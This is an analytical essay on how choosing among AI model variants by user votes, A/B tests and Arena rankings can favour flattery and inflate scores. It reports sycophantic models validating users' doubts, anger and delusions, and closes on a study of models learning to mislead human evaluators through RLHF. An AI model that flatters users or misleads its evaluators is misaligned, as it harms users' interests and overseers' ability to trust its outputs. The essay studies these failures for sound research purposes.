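Suppose a variant is harmful if its quality is at least three of the original standard deviations below the current model's. At the original spread, 0.13% of variants are harmful. Doubling the spread raises that to 6.7%, about fifty times as many, and raises the chance that a set of four contains at least one from 0.5% to 24%. Real variants need not follow a bell curve, but as the spread grows, extreme cases generally become more common much faster than the best choice improves.

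More variation helps only up to a point. In *EvoPref*, coverage was 78.2% with the smallest initial mutations, rose to 82.5% with mutations ten times as large, and fell to 74.3% with mutations a hundred times as large. Large random changes mostly damage a working model, so they fill the choice set with variants nobody would want.

The adapters that survived also differed in safety. Some scored above 0.95 for harmlessness, while others traded safety for helpfulness and scored 0.76. Because the classifier gives yes-or-no verdicts, these scores mean it flagged fewer than 5 in 100 answers from the first group and about 24 in 100 from the second. Guo and colleagues advise developers to inspect the adapters before using them, because a search for variety could also find harmful ones.

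A company can limit the danger by showing the widest range of variants only to trained testers, using recorded answers or a closed test environment, and giving the public a narrower range that has passed safety checks. But the public's choices then reveal little about the dangers the company has removed. If every variant on offer refuses to help with fraud, users' choices among them are no evidence that they would have rejected one that agreed to help.

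## When selection favours what pleases the chooser

When variants differ in how much they flatter, users can spread flattery by choosing what they like. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that users had preferred in a test. It withdrew that version within days because of its sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

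### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the model. Engineers tested many small changes to the training separately, then combined them into one candidate. Automatic tests measured the candidate's abilities in areas such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff talked to the candidate at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, the company gave the candidate to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use.

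*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o from slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

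The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. In OpenAI's account, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and the company had no launch test for it. Managers weighed the testers' unease against good results everywhere else and sided with the users who had liked the model.

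The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users on Friday. Users complained at once. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company responded on Sunday night by changing the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

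The earlier version, called GG, flattered users too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. The company rolled back to GG despite its flattery because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

HH passed the A/B test, but the test may not have caused the flattery. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

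Separating the effect of selection from that of training requires knowing how much the other finalists flattered users. If HH flattered them more than the others did, users' choices made the problem worse. If all the finalists flattered equally, the covariance in the Price equation was zero, and the test merely failed to stop a fault that training had already introduced. Neither OpenAI nor the Times has published that comparison.

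The case also gives some support to human judgment of whole variants. Experienced testers who talked to the model sensed a problem that did not show up in the automatic tests or the A/B results, but the company followed the larger group of choosers.

### A/B testing as evolution

A company that runs one A/B test after another is doing something close to evolution. Its updates act like mutations. The company keeps those that score better on its metrics, drops the rest, and builds each new model from the last one released. Engineers design the updates, but a change to a language model usually also affects behaviour that nobody meant to change, and the test measures all the effects together.

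Which variants survive depends on what the company measures. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. A spokesperson told the Times that returning users show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. A more accurate model may well bring people back, but so may one that never contradicts them, ends every answer with an offer to continue, or guesses when it should admit ignorance and risk losing them to a competitor.

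The argument that variant selection is easier to manipulate than pair rating rests on three claims. First, selection favours any trait that makes people more likely to choose a variant, whether or not anyone meant to reward that trait. Second, people who use a variant for weeks can become attached to it or form a habit, while a rater who compares two answers for a few minutes has no time to do either. Third, people cannot always tell whether a variant has helped them or only pleased them. These problems can arise even if no variant tries to manipulate anyone, because selection will spread a charming manner whatever produced it.

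The Price equation already implies that selection favours anything that moves the choice. Whether flattery does so is a question for experiments.

### Whether people choose flattering models

The experiment closest to variant selection is in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In it, 500 people discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled models, in random order and for three turns with each. All three were GPT-4o, with instructions or processing varied so that one affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. When asked which model they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

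A company that kept only the most popular of the three models would end up with one that flatters everyone, although it won only 55% of the votes. If the company instead copied each model in proportion to its votes, starting from equal numbers, the sycophantic model would make up 55% of the copies after one round, about 74% after two and 87% after three. This assumes tastes stay the same and nobody changes the models.

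In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight rounds. People rated the sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. A second experiment, in which 804 people read a reply about an invented dispute, gave the same percentages. But in the first experiment, the researchers had told the non-sycophantic model to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may reflect a dislike of being blamed. Ibrahim and colleagues avoided this problem by including a neutral model, and most people still chose the flattering one.

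More flattery does not always win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same model, each given different instructions. People were less satisfied with the "objective" version, which put accuracy before agreement, by 0.47 to 0.64 points on a five-point scale. But neither of the two deliberately sycophantic versions scored significantly higher than the ordinary model.

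In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to change its answers to factual questions. The objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers correct, the ordinary one with 59.6% and the most sycophantic one with 8.7%. A company that selected on satisfaction alone would drop the most accurate version and have little reason to prefer the ordinary version to the most sycophantic one. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the models' tone as well as how readily they agreed, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its disagreement.

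Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, even found a slight preference for less flattery. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, often after talking to a chatbot. Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% supported what the participant was already inclined to do, compared with 77% for a more sycophantic version. Participants rated the sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference could easily be chance. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, all of them leaned towards the user's view, but this tendency showed no upward trend after 2024.

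These findings are compatible if people like flattery only up to a point. A blunt model would then gain approval by becoming more agreeable, until it agreed often enough that further flattery didn't help. Selection would move models towards the level of flattery people like and keep them there. HH doesn't quite fit this explanation, because users preferred it even though its predecessor already flattered them. However, its makers had also been trying to improve its science, coding and intuition, which may account for the preference.

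The level of validation that users find comfortable is still a problem for a developer who wants to go below it. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

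Pair ratings also reward flattery, though perhaps only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human choices between answers, including votes from Chatbot Arena. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. The 54.6% vote for a sycophantic variant seems to show a stronger effect, but this may be because Ibrahim and colleagues made their variants differ sharply in sycophancy, rather than because of the selection method. Nobody has run both methods on the same models.

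### What changes over weeks of use

A longer trial partly protects people from charm. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make five variants, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned 2,028 British adults to the variants for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking variants 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the warm variants more helpful, and they liked moderate warmth better than extreme warmth.

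Attachment, by contrast, increased. On average, people felt 6 points sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking variants ended. This sadness grew over the month with every kind of variant, but faster with the relationship-seeking ones, even as people felt less understood. People who had used the relationship-seeking variants also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

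So the effect of a longer trial depends on what the company measures. If it asks how engaging people find a variant, a charming variant loses most of its advantage after a month of use. If it counts how often people return, or asks whether they would mind losing the variant, a month gives them time to become attached. OpenAI's promise after the rollback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction could therefore help or harm.

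Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Some had no AI to talk to, and the others had twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model. Users of the sycophantic model felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory between conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the model as to close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than users of the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). An A/B test would normally count users feeling more understood as a success, but would not detect their lower satisfaction with real social interactions.

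Users' attachment has already influenced a choice between whole models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it planned to shut down GPT-4o, but users protested. Within days the company decided to keep the old model for paying customers and said it would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that only 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o daily by early 2026. OpenAI set the model's retirement for 13 February, despite new protests.

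A small, devoted group helped keep GPT-4o available for about six months. The group may also have influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI considered some users' preference for GPT-4o's warmth when developing them. Picbreeder's enthusiasts, by contrast, could follow their own branch without changing anyone else's pictures.

### Telling benefit from pleasure

Users who can tell help from flattery can vote for help, but many people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues apparently could not tell the difference. They called the sycophantic model "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants used those words for the non-sycophantic model. Yet after discussing their own conflicts with the sycophantic model, they were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

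*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that a chatbot can mislead people even without complimenting them. People had to discover a hidden rule about numbers. Of those who saw random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% found it, nearly five times the share among those who consulted an ordinary chatbot. Ordinary chatbots had the same effect as chatbots told to confirm the user's guess. If every example fits a wrong guess, the user has no reason to doubt the guess, and so no reason to give the chatbot a low rating.

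But choosers are not always fooled. In the three-model test by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who picked the sycophantic model were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Some of them seem to have known that they were choosing it for company rather than advice. Conlon and Schwardmann found that the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on questions with a right answer and, despite its bias, brought people who initially leaned in opposite directions closer together. They suggest that regular users expect some flattery and allow for it.

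People probably judge help best when they can check the answer, and worst when they ask about their own conduct or relationships. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe potential for the most common problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average.

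Those ratings came only from users who chose to give them, and a conversation that might mislead someone did not necessarily do so. Sharma and colleagues did find some cases of actual harm. People who sent personal messages written by Claude sometimes regretted it soon afterwards, and a rating collected a week later could reflect that regret. But most people who acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated still held those beliefs, so their later ratings would probably be just as favourable.

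Measuring how often users return can mislead in the same way. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. Some people caught up in such conversations came back for hours every day, which would count as success if the measure were the number of returning users.

### How much pressure a test can apply

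The evidence so far concerns the direction of selection. In terms of strength, selection looks safer than training against a reward model, because each choice conveys little information. Approving or rejecting an update conveys at most one bit, and choosing among five finalists conveys at most 2.3. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Even if each had been chosen from five finalists, users' choices could have contributed no more than 12 bits in total.

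Reinforcement learning applies far more selection pressure, because it uses the scores of many answers and can exploit errors in the reward model that no rater saw. Some of these errors lead to answers that people dislike. An A/B test can catch those because real users reject the answers, but it cannot catch errors that users make themselves, such as mistaking agreement for good advice. Selection by real users therefore has fewer weaknesses than training against a reward model, which can inherit the raters' errors and add its own.

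The decision to release HH carried only one bit of information, but it could have a large effect because about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. One bit was enough because training had already made the model flattering, and the model only had to pass the test.

The effects of weak selection can also add up over many rounds. Suppose a company makes five variants of a model, keeps the most appealing one, and makes the next five from it. Suppose also that appeal and flattery have a correlation of 0.3. If appeal follows a bell curve, the best of five will be, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Flattery then rises by about 0.35 standard deviations per round (0.3 × 1.16), or 1.7 after five rounds if each new set varies as widely around its parent. Chance errors in the test would slow the rise and inflate the winner's score. The rise would stop once flattery reached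 the level that users like best.

Training and selection reinforce each other when both favour the same thing. In April 2025, OpenAI relied partly on users' approval both to train the model and to test it, so the test was poorly suited to catching errors from training. A test is more useful if it measures something that training did not reward. OpenAI later promised to add evaluations for sycophancy and to block launches over such behaviour even when A/B tests look good, which means screening variants before using users' preferences to choose among them.

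Variant selection is thus more vulnerable than pair rating to attachment and habit, but it applies much less selection pressure in each round. Whether it is more dangerous overall depends on how many rounds the company runs, how much the variants differ and what the company measures.

### When choosers reward flattery only some of the time

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes conditions under which flattery would survive selection even though most users do not reward it every time. The paper models a lineage, meaning all the copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy either completes a task or obeys a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. The environment then rewards one of the two actions, the same one for all copies. Copies that took the rewarded action each produce *m* new copies, and the others produce none.

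The mathematics is the same if the two actions are a candid answer and a flattering one. Let *p* be the share of generations in which people reward candour, and *f* the share of copies that are candid. In a generation that rewards candour, the lineage grows by a factor of *mf*. Otherwise it grows by *m*(1 − *f*). Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so long-run success depends on the average logarithm:

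G(*f*) = *p* ln(*mf*) + (1 − *p*) ln(*m*(1 − *f*)).

This is largest where *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), which means *f* = *p*. If people reward candour in 80% of generations and flattery in 20%, the lineage that grows fastest has 80% candid copies and 20% flattering ones. The table shows the results when each successful copy produces two more.

| Candid copies | Average chance that a copy succeeds | Long-run growth factor per generation |
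|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.21 |
| 90% | 74% | 1.16 |
| 100% | 80% | Dies out |

A copy in the 80/20 lineage succeeds only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), less often than one that is always candid. But flattery persists in the mixture because an all-candid lineage loses every copy the first time people reward flattery. After 100 generations, even a 90/10 lineage would be only about 1% as large as the 80/20 one.

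Under these conditions, choosers can remove flattery only if they stop rewarding it altogether. This also holds for each kind of situation separately. If people always reward candour about computer code but sometimes reward flattery about their relationships, the fastest-growing lineage will be candid about code and sometimes flattering about relationships. A developer who checked only its answers about code would miss the flattery.

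Brennan and colleagues also studied agents that learn from experience which action people reward. Suppose such an agent has learned good conduct from 100 occasions and then enters an environment that rewards only the opposite. Its usual choice reverses after about 100 contrary occasions, but the chance of at least one violation reaches 50% after only about 12. Small neural networks lost what they had learned much faster if they trained only on their latest experience. Those networks broke the rule more than 97% of the time after an average of 3.5 contrary occasions per situation, while a network that kept training on its whole history broke it only 12% of the time after 21 per situation. If language models behave similarly, a model trained to be candid could begin to flatter users soon after a company starts rewarding it only for keeping them.

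The 80/20 result depends heavily on all copies facing the same verdict at once. If they share a verdict in only half the generations, the best lineage has 88% candid copies. If each copy faces its own independent verdict, the best lineage always takes the more popular action. Ordinary users judge their own conversations separately, which is closer to this case. Flattery would then die out if only a minority of users rewarded it, but if 55% did, the fastest-growing lineage would flatter everyone. Release decisions and public scandals are closer to the shared case. When OpenAI withdrew HH, for example, it removed every copy within about a day.

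The model also assumes that unsuccessful copies leave no descendants and that the population is so large that chance does not affect the shares. Real companies often keep a disappointing version for some users, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, which reduces the need for insurance.

A more serious simplification is that the agents cannot influence what people reward. In the trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, weeks of conversation changed how much people wanted an AI companion or turned to one for advice. A flattering lineage might therefore increase the demand for flattery, so the 20% would not stay fixed. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a companion study, lets human and AI behaviour affect each other's growth. In that study, human help gives AI systems an evolutionary incentive to benefit people only if people direct that help towards aligned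 behaviour. The incentive may disappear as people lose control over which systems reproduce.

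## How picking a winner inflates its score

When a company tests twenty variants and reports the best score, that score is usually too high. Every measured score includes some luck, and the variant that comes first has probably had more good luck than the rest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It happens even if every user votes honestly, and unlike the sycophancy that passed OpenAI's A/B test, it doesn't depend on pleasing users.

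### Twenty equal variants

Suppose a company collects the same number of votes on several equally good variants. Their scores will differ anyway, because each variant meets different users and prompts. The standard error measures how far a score typically lies from the true value by chance. If these errors follow a bell curve, two scores are 1.13 standard errors apart on average, with the truth midway between them on average. The higher score is therefore too high by half that distance, or 0.56 standard errors. The excess grows with the number of variants, but more and more slowly:

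| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the top score, in standard errors | The same in points on Arena |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 11.8 |

The last column assumes a standard error of 6.3 points, roughly that of a model's Arena score after 3,000 votes. Halving the error takes four times as many votes.

The excess matters most when a company uses the score to decide whether to release a model. Suppose the company knows exactly how good its current model is and will release any variant that scores at least 10 points higher. With the same standard error, a variant that is no better than the current model has a 6% chance of passing. If the company tests twenty such variants, the chance that at least one passes is 69%.

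Safety tests have the same weakness. If a company tests twenty variants on 500 prompts each, and every variant gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts, the average variant will fail ten times but the best will fail only about five times. If the company then picked that variant and published its test result, it would report about half the true failure rate.

Picking the top scorer does no harm here, since the variants are equally good, but it is a mistake to treat its score as an accurate measure of its quality. A breeder who compared each generation's winning score with that generation's average would record steady progress even if nothing had improved.

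### When the variants really differ

If some variants are better than others, the top scorer has probably been both lucky and good. Let σ be the standard deviation of the variants' true quality and *s* the standard error of each score. The winner's score then exceeds the average by

*c* √(σ² + *s*²),

where *c* is the multiplier for the number of variants, such as 1.87 for twenty. If true quality also follows a bell curve, a share σ² / (σ² + *s*²) of this lead is real on average, and the rest is luck. For twenty variants and a standard error of 6.3 points, the lead divides as follows:

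| Standard deviation of true quality | Winner's lead over the average | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 11.8 | 0 | 11.8 |
| 6.3 points | 16.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| 20 points | 39.2 | 35.6 | 3.6 |

Larger real differences between variants raise the winner's score, but luck accounts for less of it. A big lead is therefore not in itself a sign of inflation. Inflation is worst among near-duplicates, such as variants produced by breeding.

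### From anonymous votes to a ranking

University researchers launched Arena in 2023. Users type their own prompts and vote for one of the two anonymous answers or declare a tie. Each comparison is called a battle. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the battles together. This gives each model a strength, β, that best explains its results, and Arena converts β into a score:

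score = 1000 + (400 / ln 10) β.

A model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of their battles. With a 50-point lead it should win 57%, and with a 10-point lead only 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) calculate in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the standard error for evenly matched models is about 347/√*n* points after *n* votes. That is 6.3 points after 3,000 votes and 11 after 1,000, the minimum Arena requires to list a model. Neighbouring models' scores often differ by less than that, so Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, giving the best and worst places it could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores.

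### Private tests before Llama 4

In early 2025, several companies were testing unreleased models on the site under code names. Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March and asked the models who had made them. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. They attributed ten to Google, seven to Amazon and none to academic laboratories. Arena did not require companies to publish every variant's score, so a company could release the best variant without disclosing the others. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

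Singh and colleagues simulated a family of variants with an average score of 1200 and found that testing 20 of them raised the expected best score by about 50 points. Arena objected that the increase depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily.

The objection is correct. For picking the best of 20 variants to add 50 points, the variants' scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. If each variant had received 3,000 votes, only about 3 of the 50 points would be luck, and the other 47 would be a real advantage with Arena's voters.

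The ranking can be unfair even when the selected variant really is better. In another simulation, a company with weaker models on average overtook a stronger rival by testing several variants while the rival submitted one. The ranking would correctly show which of the two released models voters preferred, but it would mislead anyone who used it to judge which company generally builds better models.

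Singh and colleagues also ran two small tests on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so chance alone can produce a 17-point gap and move a model several places. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. If the published margins are 95% intervals, this 38-point gap is a little more than twice its standard error, so voters probably did like one version more than the other.

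Arena estimated the inflation at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, but their approximation runs high, and the exact multiplier gives about 14. These estimates are close, and even the largest would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal rival only from 50% to about 53%. The dispute was mostly about real differences between variants. Arena considers it good if private testing helps companies find their best models, and pointed out that any company could do it, including Cohere, which had tested nine models that year.

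### The rules in late 2026

Arena promised in its reply that if a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. The rule it adopted in September 2025 covers more models but is less specific. Any model that a company tests anonymously and then releases gets a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough" fresh votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

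As of October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* still lets companies test several variants before a release. Arena sends them the results privately, and they can withdraw a variant during testing. Once a model is public, nobody can stop its test, and Arena publishes the score. The first demand of Singh and colleagues was that the scores of losing variants be published, but the policy does not require this.

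Arena has meanwhile become a large business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year. In October the company raised money at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena also no longer relies only on votes. A leaderboard launched in June ranks AI agents partly by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt. The Alignment Index, added in October, counts failures such as unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is complete. Picking the best of many variants would inflate these scores too.

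### Pleasing the voters

A model can also rank highly because its makers have fitted it to the tastes of Arena's voters. Unlike a score inflated by luck, this kind of score will be confirmed by fresh votes from the same people. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place in April 2025, but users who tried the public model were puzzled that it wasn't as good as they expected. A possible reason, given in *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". If a model appears on the leaderboard before its public release, Arena's rules now require its maker to confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

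Singh and colleagues tested how far such fitting can go by training three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared each copy with a Llama model on 500 Arena prompts. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Both scored about 66% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The gain was therefore specific to the kind of question asked on Arena, although some of it may reflect better answers to those questions rather than just a more popular style. Arena objected that a language model had judged these comparisons, so the experiment didn't measure human votes.

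Private testing also provides data for such fitting, since the company sees the prompts users send to its variants. When Cohere had three variants on the site instead of one, the share of prompts it could collect rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Old prompts are useful because many are repeated. About 7.3% of the prompts Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

Arena can correct for tastes it knows how to measure. LMSYS (2024), the group that started the site, introduced a ranking that controls for the length of answers and their use of headers, bold text and lists. In May 2026 Arena made similar corrections after finding that some voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation.

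An answer's position on the screen clearly has no bearing on its quality, but the role of length is harder to judge. A longer answer may win because it looks thorough or because it is thorough, and correcting for length removes credit in both cases. The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena returned to uncorrected scores for models that search the web because style affected votes differently for them.

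### Careless and dishonest votes

Careless votes shrink the gaps between models but don't change their order. If 10% of voters click at random, a true lead of 100 points shrinks to about 90. Dishonest votes raise the score of the model they favor. If 2% of the votes in a model's battles come from people who always support it, a model that would win half its battles on honest votes will win 51%, a gain of about 7 points. That is more than half the average inflation from testing twenty equal variants, and collecting more votes won't reduce it unless the share of dishonest votes falls.

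These are calculations, not measurements of what happens on Arena. Since July 2025, Arena has discarded votes from conversations in which users try to find out which model they are talking to, which are less than 4% of all votes. It also limits how often the most repeated prompts count, which removes about 10%. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, but it did not announce how many that affected. When Arena applied its filters more consistently in January 2026, the rankings barely changed, so the votes caught by that change had little influence. This doesn't show how much dishonest votes that the filters miss affect the rankings.

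### What the remedies cost

Luck is the easiest of these problems to fix. A company can choose a winner with one set of votes, then measure the winner again using only new ones. If it has tested twenty variants with 3,000 votes each, another 3,000 for the winner add only 5% to the total, though they also delay the result. If it instead pools the winner's 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, 60% of the inflation remains, or about 7 of the original 12 points.

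However, fresh votes do not show how many variants a company tried or whether it tuned them to the voters' preferences. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every variant's score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time. With three equally good variants, the average inflation would be about 5 points instead of 12. But a company limited to three variants is less likely to find a very good one, and full disclosure would reveal failed experiments and unreleased products to competitors. Some companies might respond by testing elsewhere. As a compromise, Arena could publish the number of variants and their scores without describing them.

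With that information, anyone could correct the winner's score for the number of attempts. In the example where true quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, the correction reduces the winner's 39-point lead by 9%, to about 36. Someone who knew only that the company had tested twenty variants might assume they were all equally good and subtract 12 points, more than three times the correct amount. That would penalise a company for trying variants that really differed, which is the most likely way to find a better model.

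The correction also fails if a company hides some of its attempts. The company might test a hundred variants on its own users and send only the best three to Arena. Arena collects new votes, so the earlier selection wouldn't bias the votes on those three. But they would already be the variants that best suited the company's users, and a correction based on three attempts wouldn't account for that selection.

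## What selection can and cannot detect

Even an accurate and honest vote records only what the voters noticed. People notice a variant's tone and habits within a few exchanges, because these appear in almost every answer. If people prefer a variant's manner to the current model's in 60% of comparisons, a standard statistical test has an 80% chance of detecting the preference with about 200 comparisons.

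People also catch faults that nobody had thought to test for. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4o in 2025 to draw a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, it succeeded every time. When they asked for an ape instead, it failed every time, once by drawing two raised hands that each lacked a finger. Few developers would write a test about apes' thumbs, but anyone who asks for such a picture can see the mistake. Likewise, OpenAI's expert testers sensed that GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off even though the company had no test for sycophancy. Developers can't learn what went wrong just from a vote against a variant, so they also need to let people describe the fault.

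### Rare faults

Suppose a variant makes a serious mistake in one exchange out of 1,000. Someone who tries it for 20 exchanges has a 2% chance of meeting the mistake. If a fault appears independently in a share *q* of exchanges, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* exchanges is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3/*q*, which is 3,000 here.

Detecting the same fault by counting votes takes far more. Suppose the variant and its rival are otherwise evenly matched, and the variant always loses when the fault appears. Its win rate then falls from 50% to 49.95%, a drop of 0.05 percentage points. The number of comparisons needed to detect the drop is

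*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / (*q*/2)² ≈ 7.85/*q*².

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. The 0.25 is the variance of a single even contest. If *q* is one in 1,000, the formula gives about 7.8 million comparisons.

| How often the fault appears | Chance of meeting it in 20 exchanges | Exchanges for a 95% chance of meeting it | Comparisons to detect it from votes |
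|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 88% | 29 | 785 |
| 1 in 100 | 18% | 299 | 78,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | about 3,000 | 7.8 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | about 30,000 | 785 million |

When a fault becomes ten times rarer, people need ten times as many exchanges to encounter it but a hundred times as many votes to detect it, because the votes from exchanges where nothing went wrong obscure the few that the fault affected.

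Breeding is even less likely to reveal a rare fault. Someone who breeds language models for 20 generations and reads one answer from each of 15 variants per generation sees 300 answers. If every variant had the fault at a rate of one in 1,000 answers, they would have a 26% chance of seeing it at least once. If they did see it, they would probably reject the variant that made the mistake and breed from another with the same fault.

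A popular chatbot gets enough use to reach most of the numbers in the table. If 500 million people each had ten exchanges a week, a fault in one exchange per 1,000 would appear five million times a week. However, the calculation assumes that everyone who encounters the fault recognises it. If only one in ten does, and the others vote as if nothing were wrong, the win rate drops by only 0.005 percentage points, and detecting that takes 785 million comparisons.

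Voters can even favour a faulty answer. An invented statistic, for instance, may make an answer more convincing to people who don't check it. Suppose 10% of people recognise the invention and reject the answer, while the other 90% prefer it to the rival answer 60% of the time. The faulty answer then wins 54% of its comparisons (0.9 × 0.6), and collecting more votes makes it more likely to win overall. In this example, selection works against the faulty answer only if more than one person in six recognises the invention.

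Written reports make better use of a model's many users than votes do. If one pharmacist spots a dangerous dose and sends in the conversation, the report can reveal a fault that millions of votes would not, provided that someone at the company reads it.

Real faults tend to cluster around particular topics. A fault that appears in one exchange per 1,000 overall may appear in one of every ten exchanges about a particular medicine and nowhere else. Testers will never see it unless they ask about that medicine, however long they talk to the model. If they ask only about that medicine, about 29 exchanges give them a 95% chance of seeing the fault, but someone must first suspect that the model answers questions about it badly.

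### Work that the chooser cannot judge

People can also examine a faulty output and still approve it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using programming problems and questions about long texts. They gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct, and compared models before and after RLHF.

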